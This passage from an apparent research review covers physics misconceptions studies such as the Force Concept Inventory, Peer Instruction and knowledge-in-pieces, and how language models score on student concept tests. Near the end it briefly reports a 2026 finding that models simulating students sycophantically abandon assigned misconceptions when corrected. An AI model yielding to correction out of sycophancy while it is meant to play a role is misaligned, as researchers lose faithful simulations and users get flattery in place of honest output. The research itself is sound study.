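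Students can still hold the dominance principle after earning a physics degree. Hestenes interviewed 16 first-year graduate students about the FCI questions they had missed, and three of them did not understand the third law. He had them draw the forces on each vehicle separately and then on the two vehicles together, and none of the three could do it correctly. Like beginners, they confused the third law, which is about forces on two different objects, with the balance of forces on a single object. The car and the truck push on each other equally, but the pushes don't cancel because they act on different vehicles. A student who misses this can easily think that nothing should move.

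Hestenes used questions to get each student to see that if the two forces were unequal, the pair of vehicles would accelerate with no outside push. All three students could then find and correct their mistakes. They apparently had much of the knowledge they needed but had not used it on the test.

### What an FCI score measures

Hestenes and colleagues consider the whole test a very good detector of Newtonian thinking but warn against giving much weight to any one question. Swackhamer interviewed 20 of Wells's students about their answers. Students who understood a concept rarely chose a wrong option, but students fairly often chose the right option for a wrong reason. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat a score as an upper limit on a student's understanding, except perhaps when the score is above about 80%.

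Students can answer two of the questions correctly for the wrong reasons. One was meant to test whether students can combine two forces on the same object, but a student who thinks the stronger force simply wins can reach the same answer. The other is about friction, and a student may answer it correctly because she thinks a moving object uses up its impetus. Hestenes and colleagues conceded that both questions could be dropped.

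Other errors had nothing to do with physics. Ten of the 16 graduate students had moderate to severe difficulty understanding English text, usually because they overlooked small words such as prepositions. The designers discarded two questions that most people misread. At Harvard, students took the test on computers that did not let them return to earlier questions, and some reported noticing a mistake too late to fix it. These performance failures make students' understanding look worse than it is.

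The case for the test's validity has some weaknesses. Hestenes and colleagues did not repeat the formal checks done on the older test because they considered the two tests very similar. There were few interviews, and the test's designers conducted them.

It is also unclear whether the total score measures one thing. The paper divides the concept of force into six parts, including the three laws and the way forces combine, and describes all six as necessary. Two students could each score 60%, one failing mainly on the third law and the other on gravity. If the six parts belong to a single concept, students who do well on one should tend to do well on the others, but the paper's class averages cannot show whether they do. The next section covers whether students' mistakes form a consistent theory.

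### How much does teaching help?

Courses start with students at different levels, so researchers often compare them by normalised gain, also known as Hake's gain. It is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Here "pre" and "post" are the average scores, in per cent, before and after the course. At Arizona State University, students in one conventional course went from 52% to 63% on the FCI. They gained 11 of a possible 48 points, so g = 11/48 = 0.23. The visiting physicist Alan Van Heuvelen tried out new teaching methods in a preparatory course for students with weaker backgrounds. Those students also finished at 63%, but they had started at 34%, so their normalised gain was 29/66 = 0.44, nearly twice that of the conventional course.

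The table below adds results from other courses. The Harvard gains are Mazur's published figures, which differ slightly from gains calculated from the rounded averages. The other gains are calculated from the averages in Hestenes and colleagues' paper.

| Course | Students | Before | After | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona high schools, regular physics | 612 | 27% | 48% | 0.29 |
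| Wells's high-school class, regular physics | 18 | 28% | 64% | 0.50 |
| Arizona State, conventional | 139 | 52% | 63% | 0.23 |
| Arizona State, Van Heuvelen's course | 116 | 34% | 63% | 0.44 |
| Harvard 1990, conventional | 121 | 70% | 78% | 0.25 |
| Harvard 1991, Peer Instruction | 177 | 71% | 85% | 0.49 |
| Harvard 1997, Peer Instruction | 117 | 67% | 92% | 0.74 |

In all the courses with higher gains, students did more than listen. Wells replaced lectures with computer-based laboratory work and a lot of class discussion, and Van Heuvelen used similar techniques. In Peer Instruction, Mazur's method, the teacher speaks briefly and then poses a conceptual question. Students answer it alone, try to convince their neighbours, and answer again. On one question about buoyancy, 29% of students switched from a wrong answer to the right one after the discussion, and 3% switched the other way.

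Better lecturing seems to make much less difference. Halloun and Hestenes compared four professors who taught the same course at Arizona State. One stressed concepts and careful definitions, one worked hard on demonstrations, one worked through many problems, and one was new to the course and followed the textbook closely. Their students improved by the same small amount on the earlier test.

These comparisons are not controlled experiments. Wells's class was small, and he had helped to write the test, although the paper says he did not teach to it. Mazur's 1990 class did not take the test at the start of the course, so its starting score is an average from later years. From 1995 he also used a new textbook. Adopting a new method did not always raise scores. The Arizona high-school teachers attended a six-week workshop on Wells's method and tried it the following year, but their students'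 scores hardly changed, which is why the table combines both years. Hestenes and colleagues think the teachers were so absorbed in the computers and laboratory activities that they missed the ideas that make the method work.

Even so, the differences matter for any comparison with models. At the end of these courses, the average share of wrong answers ranged from 8% to 52%. A language model that got 20% of the questions wrong would look worse than Mazur's students of 1997 and much better than a typical high-school class in Arizona.

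### Solving problems without understanding them

Ordinary physics exams may not reveal the misconceptions. In *Peer Instruction*, Mazur (1997) describes how he began putting pairs of questions on his exams after his students did poorly on Halloun and Hestenes's test. The two questions in each pair covered the same topic, but one required a calculation and the other only a grasp of the basic ideas.

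His published example is about electric circuits. In the conceptual question, a battery lights three identical bulbs in a row, and closing a switch lets the current bypass one of them. Students had to decide whether the brightness of the bulbs, the current from the battery and other quantities would increase, decrease or stay the same. The bypassed bulb goes out and the other two get brighter, because the battery now drives current through less resistance. In the conventional question, students had to calculate a current and a voltage from the values of two batteries and three resistors. This required setting up and solving two equations using Kirchhoff's laws, the standard rules for currents and voltages in a circuit.

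The students averaged 4.9 points out of 10 on the conceptual question and 6.9 on the calculation, though most physicists would call the conceptual question easier. Thirty-nine percent of the students scored more than three points lower on the conceptual question than on the calculation, while only 9% had a gap that large in the other direction. Some got full marks on the calculation and zero on the conceptual question. Over 40% of the class believed that closing the switch would not change the battery's current but only split it between two paths, and many of these students still solved the equations. Mazur reports the same pattern for many similar pairs of questions that semester.

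The marking probably exaggerates the difference in this example. All five parts of the conceptual question concern the effect of the same switch, so one wrong belief can cost a student most of the marks. Mazur attributes a large cluster of students with 2 points to the belief that the current splits. He argues that students with such a basic misunderstanding could still do the calculation because they had memorised procedures that work on standard problems.

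If so, more practice on standard problems might not help. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students in Korea who estimated that they had solved between 300 and 2,900 physics problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but they still had many of the well-known difficulties with basic mechanics. The number of problems they had solved correlated only weakly with their conceptual understanding.

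The students' remaining difficulties are better evidence than the weak correlation. Few people can remember how many problems they have solved, and errors in their estimates would weaken any correlation. Every student had also solved at least 300 problems, so the study can't show the effect of the first few hundred. But the students still had these difficulties after solving so many problems, which suggests that the practice left something out.

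Problem solving and conceptual understanding are related, however. In three university classes, Halloun and Hestenes found that scores on their conceptual test at the start of the course correlated at about 0.56 with students' total exam scores, and the exams consisted mainly of problems. Understanding concepts may help students solve problems more than solving problems helps them understand concepts. In 1991, after switching to Peer Instruction and spending less lecture time on problem solving, Mazur reused his 1985 final exam, and the average rose from 62.7 to 69.4 out of 100. The two groups of students may have differed in other ways, but the new method at least doesn't seem to have harmed their problem solving.

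### Could the students state the laws?

None of these studies measured the conditional gap. The coin, tube and FCI questions are all application tasks, and the students' ability to state the laws is only inferred from the courses they had taken. Mazur tested the same students twice, but both of his circuit questions were application tasks, and students could solve one of them by following a procedure. Kim and Pak's comparison has the same limitation.

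The graduate interviews come closer. Hestenes found that only two of the 16 students really understood buoyancy. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, which says that a fluid pushes an object up with a force equal to the weight of the fluid it displaces. But they did not know that this force arises because the pressure is greater at the bottom of the object than at the top. This is a gap between stating a principle and explaining it in the same people, but there were only about five of them.

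We can use the University of Pittsburgh data described earlier to estimate limits on the conditional gap for the third law. After their course, 39% of students still thought that the truck pushes harder. Suppose that 90% of them could state the law by then. If the 10% who couldn't state it all got the question wrong, then 29 out of every 90 who could state it misapplied it, a conditional gap of 32%. If everyone who got the question wrong could state the law, the gap would be 43%. The gap could be zero only if at least 39% of students finished a physics course unable to state Newton's third law, which is hard to believe given Mazur's experience as a teacher.

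These findings support one part of Mancoridis and colleagues' premise about people and count against another. As the premise requires, physics students mostly misunderstood force in a few structured ways. The same mistakes recurred in their written answers, and Swackhamer was amazed at how predictable their explanations were. But knowing a correct definition does not seem to rule out those mistakes. A keystone set for Newton's third law would have to include questions like the one about the truck, because a student who believes in the dominance principle can still recite the law.

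## Are misconceptions consistent theories or separate pieces, and do they go away?

Predictable mistakes in a class do not show that each student has a consistent belief. If half of the answers to a set of questions rely on the idea that motion needs a force, half of the students may apply that idea every time, or all of them may apply it half of the time. This matters for the potemkin framework because a few questions can show which theory someone has if people hold a few consistent theories. If their answers instead depend on small details of each question, there are many more possible misunderstandings, and a short keystone set would miss many of them.

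### Naive theories and knowledge in pieces

McCloskey, one of the researchers behind the curved-tube study, argued in 1983 that people's ideas about impetus amount to a naive theory of motion. In *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force* (2004), diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly describe this as a view in which the impetus theory competes directly with Newton's when students learn physics.

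Stella Vosniadou, who studies how children's concepts change, holds a milder version of this view. She thinks children have a framework theory, a set of mostly unconscious assumptions about the physical world, which limits the explanations they can come up with. For example, a child who assumes that unsupported objects fall may conclude that people live on top of a pancake-shaped Earth. She doesn't claim that children reason like scientists, since children don't know they have a theory and don't clearly separate it from the evidence.

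DiSessa's account, known as knowledge in pieces, replaces such a theory with hundreds or thousands of small expectations that people draw from everyday experience. He calls them phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. One is that more effort brings more result. People rarely put p-prims into words and see no need to explain them, and the details of a situation determine which ones come to mind. In diSessa's view, McCloskey's impetus theory is about half a dozen p-prims that come together in certain situations.

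If misconceptions are consistent theories, people should use the same idea on every problem it covers, and a population should contain only a few different theories. If misconceptions are separate pieces, people's answers should change with details that a physicist would ignore. Some older results favour separate pieces. diSessa and colleagues describe a study in which Ranney asked people to draw the path of a pendulum bob released in mid-swing and of a trapeze artist who lets go. Only 20% made matching predictions. Even among people who called the two situations fundamentally similar, only 31% of the drawn paths matched.

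In another study they describe, by Anderson and colleagues, students' predictions varied with the context, but their explanations were relatively consistent. If that is typical, people may look more coherent on statement tasks than on application tasks.

### Greek and American children

Ioannides and Vosniadou (2002), in *The Changing Meanings of Force*, interviewed 105 children at a school in Thessaloniki, from kindergarten to ninth grade. The children looked at drawings of stones and balloons that were lying still, falling or flying through the air, or that a man was trying to push. In 27 questions, they had to say whether there was a force on each object and why. Ioannides and Vosniadou looked for four meanings of "force", which lead to different answers:

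| Meaning of "force" | Heavy stone at rest | Man pushes the stone but can't move it | Stone in flight after a throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (a property of heavy objects) | Force | Force, because the stone is heavy | Same force as at rest |
| Acquired (a property of moving objects) | No force | No force | Force from the throw |
| Push or pull | No force | Force from the man | No force |
| Gravity | Gravity | Gravity | Gravity |

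They counted a child as consistent if all her answers fitted one of these meanings, or a combination in which each meaning covered its own type of situation. By this standard, 88.6% of the children were consistent.

However, the standard for consistency was generous. Only 30 of the 93 consistent children used just one of the four meanings in its basic form. Most of the others combined meanings, for example by saying that a heavy stone has a force at rest and gains more when someone throws it. We would also expect children to use one idea for still objects and another for moving ones if each situation triggered a different piece of knowledge. Ioannides and Vosniadou also settled on the combinations after seeing the answers, and then counted how many of those same answers the combinations covered.

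diSessa and colleagues repeated most of the study with 30 American children, from preschool to high school, and tested them against the categories from the Greek study. Only five children fitted any category on all ten sets of questions. All five were in the category that combined gravity with other forces, which diSessa and colleagues consider too vague to show what a child thinks. The preschoolers' answers were hard to interpret, and some blamed "little lobsters" for the forces. But even without the preschoolers, and with two mismatches allowed, only 10 of the other 21 children fitted a category.

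The Greek categories might have been the wrong ones for American children. To check, diSessa and colleagues compared every child's answers with every other child's. If the children had shared seven meanings, at least 55 pairs should have matched closely. Random answers would have produced almost no matches. Eleven pairs matched, so the children were not guessing, but they didn't seem to share a handful of theories either. Unlike the Greek scoring, this comparison allowed no leeway, so it may understate how much the children agreed.

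It is unclear why the two studies got such different results. diSessa and colleagues suggest that language may have contributed, because *dynamis*, the Greek word for force, also means strength or power, and it is natural to say that a heavy stone has strength. Greek pupils may also have learned about forces earlier, or the American interviewers may have given children more time to reconsider. Some of the inconsistency may have been slips, since 4 of the 21 older children changed their answers when the interviewers repeated an identical question. Vosniadou and diSessa were also testing claims about their own theories, so each team had a stake in the result.

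The better evidence for pieces comes from extra questions that diSessa designed to trigger different p-prims. One pair of questions was about a ball circling on a string and a ball circling inside a tube. The two situations are equivalent in Newtonian physics, but 12 of 18 children said the forces were different. Another question asked which way a yo-yo would roll if someone gently pulled its string. It rolls towards the pull, as five of eight preschoolers predicted, but all six high-school students said it would roll the other way. They had all correctly said that a block moves in the direction of a push. diSessa and colleagues think that older students have learned that forces make round things spin, and apply this to the yo-yo. A single theory of force would not easily explain why the students treated the yo-yo and the block differently.

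Further studies have found different levels of consistency. In *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, Clark and colleagues (2014) report that earlier studies found differences between every city and country they compared. Their own study found no difference between two Turkish cities, but did find differences between grade levels and academic majors. Neither the Greek nor the American figure should therefore be treated as typical of children in general.

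### Measuring how much students mix ideas

In *Model Analysis*, Bao and Redish developed a way to measure consistency in a large class. Their "models" are the ideas students use to answer questions, such as the idea that there is always a force in the direction of motion. Researchers identify the common ideas through interviews, then match each option on a multiple-choice test to one of them.

Suppose there are two ideas, A (correct) and B (wrong), and a student uses A on a share p of the questions and B on the rest. Bao and Redish represent her by a vector of the square roots of these shares:

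u = (√p, √(1 − p))

Multiplying every entry of the vector by every entry, including itself, gives a small matrix called the outer product:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | p | √(p(1 − p)) |
| B | √(p(1 − p)) | 1 − p |

Because of the square roots, the diagonal entries are the original shares. The off-diagonal entries are zero for a student who always uses the same idea and reach their maximum of 0.5 for a student who uses each idea half the time. The class matrix is the average of all the students' matrices.

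Bao and Redish illustrate this with two imaginary classes of 100 students who answer four questions. In the first, 50 students always use A. Their vector is (1, 0), so their matrix has a 1 in the A–A position and zeros elsewhere. The other 50 always use B, which puts the 1 in the B–B position. In the second class, every student uses A on two questions and B on the other two. Each vector is (√0.5, √0.5), and every entry of each matrix is 0.5. The class averages are:

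| Entry of the class matrix | Half always use A, half always use B | Everyone uses each idea half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A–A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B–B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A–B and B–A | 0 | 0.5 |

Both classes score 50%, so their diagonal entries are the same and only the off-diagonal entries differ. In this simple case, a teacher could also see the difference from individual scores, because half of the first class would get full marks and the other half zero. The method is more useful when there are several wrong ideas, since a student who gets zero might rely on one of them or switch between two.

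The example also bears on whether the FCI measures a single concept. Bao and Redish cite a factor analysis of the FCI, a statistical search for groups of questions that students tend to get right or wrong together. It found no distinct group except the questions on Newton's third law. They point out that this could happen even if all the students had the same two ideas about a topic. If students switch between the ideas unpredictably, getting one question right does little to predict whether they will get the next one right.

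Bao and Redish then applied their method to five FCI questions on force and motion, using data from 14 classes at the University of Maryland. In the classes with traditional problem-solving sessions, the share of answers based on the Newtonian idea rose from 27% to 46% during the course, and the off-diagonal entry for the two main ideas rose from 0.22 to 0.25. Bao and Redish conclude that most students used the wrong idea consistently before the course and were inconsistent after it.

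The figures support the second claim only narrowly and don't support the first. Over five questions, a student who always uses the same idea contributes 0 to the off-diagonal average. One who splits her answers 4–1 contributes √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.40, and one who splits them 3–2 contributes 0.49. If we ignore the few answers that fitted neither idea, an average of 0.25 means between 51% and 63% of students mixed the two ideas after the course. The same calculation gives 45% to 55% before the course, so no more than about half the students can have used the wrong idea every time. The course seems to have changed how often students used the Newtonian idea much more than it changed how many of them mixed the two.

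These calculations also show that one careless answer can make a consistent student look thoroughly mixed, because a 4–1 split counts for almost as much as a 3–2 split. Bao and Redish accept that random errors occur, but they interpret inconsistent answers as a property of the student and leave the question of how to handle errors to later work.

### Do the old ideas go away?

Teaching often adds a new idea without removing the old one. In the Greek study, 16 of the 30 ninth-graders gave answers in the category for gravity and other forces, and all 16 also thought that a thrown object carries a force from the person who threw it. Vosniadou calls such combinations synthetic, because children fit what they learn at school into the theory they already have. Old ideas should also survive on diSessa's account, because learning physics mainly changes when people use their p-prims and how much they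 rely on them. Their persistence is therefore little help in choosing between the two accounts.

Those ninth-graders still gave wrong answers, however. It is harder to find out whether someone who now answers correctly still has the old idea. One approach is to compare statements on which science and intuition agree with statements on which they conflict. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* describes a task of this kind, in which children judged whether statements were true:

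| | Intuition suggests true | Intuition suggests false |
|---|---|---|
| Scientifically true | Tigers need nutrients | Bacteria need nutrients |
| Scientifically false | Fire needs nutrients | Forks need nutrients |

These examples are based on the expectation that children associate life with things that move by themselves, which makes the statement about fire tempting and the one about bacteria less so. If people who know the science still take longer over fire and bacteria than over tigers and forks, the old association may be interfering. *Implicit associations of teleology and essentialism concepts with genetics concepts* summarises several experiments with timed tasks, in which participants answered faster and more accurately when a statement agreed with intuition. This held across a wide variety of scientific topics, and the paper interprets it as a sign that intuitions remain after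 teaching.

A delay alone doesn't show that people still find the old idea tempting. Most people know more about tigers than about bacteria, and may hesitate over bacteria for that reason. They may also need extra time to recall a scientific rule, even if the old idea no longer tempts them. Errors that appear under time pressure and disappear when people have longer to think are stronger evidence.

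Some of this evidence concerns teleological explanations, which explain things by a purpose, as in "rain falls so that plants can grow". According to *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, even physical scientists accepted more unwarranted teleological explanations when they had to work quickly. Their accuracy on other material stayed high, which makes general carelessness a less likely cause. Humanities scholars showed the same effect.

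*Means to an end* found a similar effect of time pressure in a later experiment. Participants judged nine statements expressing teleological misconceptions. Those who had to answer quickly accepted 5.86 on average, compared with 4.52 for those who had to wait before answering. But the second group still accepted half, so many of these people had apparently never learned to reject the misconceptions. The experiment shows that hurrying makes the errors more common, but not whether old beliefs survive in people who know better. The results for scientists are more relevant to that question, and they suggest that a human baseline measured without a time limit could miss misconceptions that experts still fall back on when they hurry.

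## How do models do on physics tests written for students?

The wrong options on the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) are common student beliefs, so researchers can use the test to count a model's mistakes and check whether students make the same ones. Researchers were already giving it to ChatGPT in January 2023, about two months after the program's release.

### The first scores

Kortemeyer (2023), in *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, gave ChatGPT all 30 questions once, describing the figures in words because ChatGPT could not see pictures. It got 18 right (60%). Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt, in *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, report a lower average of 51% over eight runs. In most of those runs, ChatGPT answered the whole test in a single conversation.

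West (2023), in *AI and the FCI*, gave ChatGPT 23 of the 30 questions on the Force Concept Inventory, leaving out seven that relied too much on figures. He made each question self-contained because ChatGPT could use only about 3,000 words of a conversation at a time, and he asked for a letter and a brief explanation. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, got 15 right (65%). GPT-4, released that March, got 22 right (96%). It missed only a question about pushing a box against friction, and its answer would have been correct if air resistance mattered. When West told it to ignore air resistance, it answered correctly.

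At the end of a course West had taught, 415 students had a median score of 56%. GPT-3.5 scored higher on the questions it could attempt, but West points out that counting the seven it couldn't attempt as failures would lower its score to 50%.

In the rest of Kortemeyer's course, ChatGPT made calculation errors on 25 of 51 numerical homework problems, and often could not correct them even after Kortemeyer pointed them out. Mazur's students, by contrast, did better on calculations than on concepts. This particular difference did not last, because later models can write code to do their calculations.

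### Were they students' mistakes?

Some of ChatGPT's errors resembled those students make. Kortemeyer found several related to impetus. For example, ChatGPT's answers implied that an object moves off in the direction of a new force regardless of how it was already moving, and returns to its old motion when the force stops. Two other answers were consistent with the belief that the more active object exerts the greater force, although in the same run ChatGPT correctly answered that a truck and a car exert equal forces when they collide. Students' answers also change with the situation, as diSessa and colleagues found.

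Wheeler and Scherr (2023), in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, conclude that ChatGPT's answers agreed with accurate theory but were often wrong when applied to a specific system. In one case, someone kicks a sliding hockey puck at right angles to its path. ChatGPT added the puck's original speed to the speed from the kick as if both were in the same direction, a common student error.

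The overall pattern was less like that of students. In the eight runs that Wheeler and colleagues report, ChatGPT got 88% on the questions about Newton's third law but only 19% on those about the second. Each law had only four questions, but ChatGPT seems to have done best on the third, which students find especially hard because of the dominance principle. Perhaps it had learned from many explanations of the truck example.

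Other errors were stranger. In studies by West and by Wheeler and colleagues, ChatGPT said that a rocket in deep space would move in a circle if its engine pushed it sideways. West doubts that many first-year students would imagine this. ChatGPT still chose the right option in West's study, that the rocket speeds up, but in Wheeler and colleagues' study it concluded that the speed stays constant.

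In West's study, GPT-3.5 answered 15 of 23 questions correctly. For five of those 15, including the rocket question, its explanation contained an error no expert would make. Its explanations for the other ten were sound, and its explanations for the eight wrong answers were badly confused. West judged 20 of GPT-4's 23 explanations entirely correct and the other three nearly so.

One of the confused explanations shows why an answer letter alone is weak evidence of a misconception. The question was about a ball swinging in a circle on a string that breaks while the ball is moving north. GPT-3.5 correctly stated that the ball would continue in a straight line, but chose an option in which it curves to the west. This looks like the mistake students made about the curved tube, but GPT-3.5 claimed that gravity would pull the ball down, and so to the west, and didn't mention any lingering circular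 push.

Kortemeyer gives another example of an answer that didn't follow from the working. ChatGPT had to decide whether two blocks ever had the same speed, given their positions at regular intervals. It calculated that one moved at a steady 2 metres per second while the other sped up from 1 to 3.5, and concluded that their speeds were never equal, even though the second block must have passed through 2 at some point. Kortemeyer calls this a logical error, but ChatGPT also miscalculated some of the distances, including the one for the interval in which the blocks' average speeds were equal.

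### Had the models seen the test?

A student who has seen an exam in advance may do well without understanding the subject. So may a model whose training data include the test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. Contamination is a serious threat to tests borrowed from education, because teachers have used the best ones for decades and researchers have discussed them at length.

West thought contamination was unlikely in his study. The FCI's distributors try to keep its solutions private, and many copies he found online were scanned images that a program collecting text could not read. The answers were usually stored apart from the questions. He also checked that Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages used to train ChatGPT, had not indexed the sites he knew of that might contain solutions. But he could check only those sites, and OpenAI had not published its full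 training data.

Changing the questions is a more direct test. Kortemeyer changed the scenario and the order of the options in one FCI question, and ChatGPT still got it right. West reworded some questions, for instance by replacing a boy who throws a steel ball with a girl who tosses a rock. GPT-3.5 generally kept its correct answers but sometimes changed its wrong ones, and GPT-4's answers didn't change.

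These results make it unlikely that the models had only memorised the answer letters, but the models may still have been familiar with the problems. For example, a model that has read many discussions of Clement's coin question could recognise it even if the object and the thrower were changed. Ruling this out requires new questions.

Contamination can also make a model less useful for checking translations of a test. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) has a model answer a concept inventory before and after translation, to help check that the translation preserves the physics. If the questions were in the model's training data, it might answer them correctly even when they are poorly translated.

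### Reading the figures

Models that accept images can take the tests as students see them. Polverini and Gregorcic (2023) gave ChatGPT-4 a test about graphs of motion soon after it began accepting images (*Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*). On average it did about as well as students taking high-school physics, but it got different questions right. It usually proposed a sensible strategy and reasoned correctly, but it had trouble reading the graphs.

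Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this kind, *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*. They gave GPT-4o screenshots from 54 concept inventories in up to 35 languages, three times each, and asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing an option. It averaged 71% on the English versions. In 69% of the available comparisons across languages, it beat the published average for undergraduates who had taken a course. On the graph test it scored 55% in English, compared with 59% for students on an older version of the test.

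GPT-4o got 81% of text-only questions right and 79% of questions with a figure it didn't need, so the presence of a figure did little harm. Its score fell to 49% on questions that required the figure. Some of that drop could be due to harder physics in those questions. The study doesn't report how students did on each group of questions, so we can't rule this out.

GPT-4o's FCI score also varied with the test's language, from 20% in Punjabi, which is what guessing would produce, to 74% in Portuguese. The physics was the same in both, so poor reading of words, like poor reading of pictures, can lower a score.

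When GPT-4o got a question wrong all three times, it chose the same wrong option every time in 53% of cases. If it had picked at random from four wrong options, this would have happened about 6% of the time. Its errors were evidently systematic, but Kortemeyer and colleagues didn't check whether it preferred the same wrong options as students.

Performance also varies widely between models. *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2025) tested 15 models on 102 questions with visual content, and their scores ranged from 21% to 76%. The more expensive models did not always score higher.

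### A test that was not online

In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) dealt with contamination by using a new test. Its 21 questions are about how motion looks from different frames of reference, such as a riverbank and a moving boat. The researchers tested three models in December 2025 and January 2026, when neither the questions nor the answers were online. They gave each model a screenshot of every question 30 times and asked it to describe the picture, work through the physics and then choose a letter.

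The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the questions and on the whole test. The students were 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento. The main comparison used GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode, while both Gemini models had reasoning on.

| Question | Students | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
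| Drone seen from a boat | 84 | 93 | 40 | 0 | 13 |
| Liquid on a frictionless slope | 21 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 90 |
| Liquid on a slope with friction | 39 | 57 | 33 | 3 | 13 |
| Pendulum in free fall | 31 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| All 21 questions | 62 | 97 | 89 | 73 | 86 |

The high averages show that models can do well on conceptual questions they have not seen, though the physics behind them is in any textbook. The difference between GPT-5.2's 73% and GPT-4's 96% on the FCI is not good evidence of memorisation, because West described the figures to GPT-4 in words, while GPT-5.2 had to read the pictures. In the new study, 114 of GPT-5.2's 168 wrong answers came from four questions on which misreading the picture was the main problem.

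The clearest case is a question about a drone that flies straight across a river while Alice travels along it in a boat. Students had to compare the drone's speed relative to Alice with its speed relative to someone sitting on a bridge. It is greater relative to Alice, because from the boat the drone also seems to move backwards along the river. In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 answered that the comparison couldn't be made without knowing the speeds. It had misread the picture as showing the drone flying partly along the river, in which case its answer would have been right.

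These answers would count as 30 failures to apply a principle in a conditional gap, even though the model misread the figure and applied the principle correctly to the scene it described. More reasoning barely helped on the drone question, but it eliminated the errors on the pendulum question, where the model's physics was wrong. Experimenters who want to measure knowing–doing gaps should therefore describe the figures in words, or at least check how the model interprets them.

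The wording of a question can cause similar trouble. The English translation of one question used "comoving", which has a technical meaning in Einstein's theory of relativity that the Italian original lacks. GPT-5.2 got this question wrong 97% of the time. After Tufino and colleagues changed the word to "attached", it got the question right 80% of the time, compared with 87% for the students.

Correct answers could also hide errors. On the question about the frictionless slope, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 runs but always chose the right answer, because its mistake affected only one of the wrong options. Swackhamer's interviews had revealed the same problem in students.

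### Wrong options made for people

Tufino and colleagues conclude that the models did not reproduce students' usual difficulties. One of their reasons is that each model tended to concentrate on a single wrong option, while students' answers were more spread out. This is weak evidence, because 30 answers from one model are more like one student answering 30 times than like 30 students, and one student would probably repeat the same answer too.

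The particular wrong options that the models chose are better evidence. The study lists the most common wrong option on each question for the students and for each model. There were 20 cases in which a model made any errors on a question, and its most common wrong option matched the students' in only seven of them, about as many as choosing at random among three wrong options would produce. In all seven, the model usually answered correctly. Whenever a model chose the same wrong option in more than a quarter of its runs, that option was not the students' most common one.

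A high score on a concept inventory is probably less of an achievement for a language model than for a student. The wrong options are tempting to people partly because people have spent their lives pushing things and watching them slow down. A model has learned about motion from text, much of it written by people who know the physics, although it can pick up students' mistakes from text too.

Mancoridis and colleagues worry that a model given a human exam might also have a misunderstanding that none of the options fits. On the pendulum question, the correct answer was that the weight, attached to a rigid rod, moves in a circle at constant speed. In 12 runs, GPT-5.2 argued that the weight would move in a straight line, but then chose a parabola as the closest description. Apparently the test didn't offer a straight line as an option. The mismatch between the model's explanation and its answer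 may have come from the test's design as much as from the model.

### Can models imitate students?

Field-testing new questions with representative groups of students is difficult. If models could answer as students do, researchers could try out the questions on them. *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023) explored this by prompting GPT-4 to answer the FCI as if it were students from different cohorts.

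West had little success with a similar idea. He asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as a high-school novice who did not yet understand Newton's laws. On 13 questions, the most common answer among his students before the course was wrong. GPT-3.5 chose that answer only four times, and many of its explanations still mentioned forces and accelerations. Some cited Newton's laws by name. GPT-4 imitated the students even less well than random guessing would have, because it kept presenting correct answers as intuition.

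Those models are old, but the problem persists in a different form. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that models playing students drop the assigned misconception whenever they are corrected and work out the answer from what they know. Halloun and Hestenes found that real students are often harder to persuade. A simulated class would therefore be a poor substitute for people in a human baseline, particularly if the experiment involved feedback.

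## Do the same gaps appear in mathematics?

Mazur's students could calculate the currents in a circuit while holding a false belief about how currents behave. School mathematics has many similar cases, because a pupil can follow a rule and get right answers without knowing why the rule works. Often nobody notices until she meets a problem that the rule doesn't quite fit.

### Rules without reasons

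In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, Skemp (1976) argues that teachers and pupils use the word "understanding" for two different things. Relational understanding is knowing both what to do and why. Instrumental understanding is having a rule and being able to use it, or "rules without reasons". Many researchers now draw much the same distinction between conceptual and procedural knowledge.

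In one of Skemp's examples, a student teacher asked a class for the area of a field measuring 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The children answered 300 square centimetres. When he asked why it wasn't 300 square yards, they said that area is always in square centimetres. They could multiply length by breadth, but they apparently didn't know that the product is a number of squares, so both sides must be in the same unit.

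Skemp also describes a boy who had learned to multiply decimals by dropping the decimal points, multiplying the whole numbers, and putting the point back so that the answer had as many decimal places as the two numbers had together. This works because tenths times tenths makes hundredths. He then used the same method for division. For 4.8 ÷ 0.6, he worked out 48 ÷ 6 = 8, put back two decimal places and got 0.08. The right answer is 8, because the tenths cancel in division. The same boy got ten questions right by subtracting two angles of a triangle from 180° to find the third, then got five wrong by using the same method for exterior angles.

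This boy has a knowing–doing gap if the statement task is to give the rule, but not if it is to explain why the rule works, which he couldn't do. He can state the rule perfectly and still misuse it because the rule he learned doesn't include where it stops working.

Skemp compares instrumental understanding to knowing a few fixed routes through a town. A person who knows only the routes is lost after one wrong turn, while a person with a mental map can work out where she is and find a new way. Someone who watches both walk from A to B can't tell which one has the map. For the same reason, Skemp thinks it is very hard to infer a pupil's reasoning from written answers, and he recommends talking to the pupil. The same difficulty applies to any keystone question that a memorised rule can answer.

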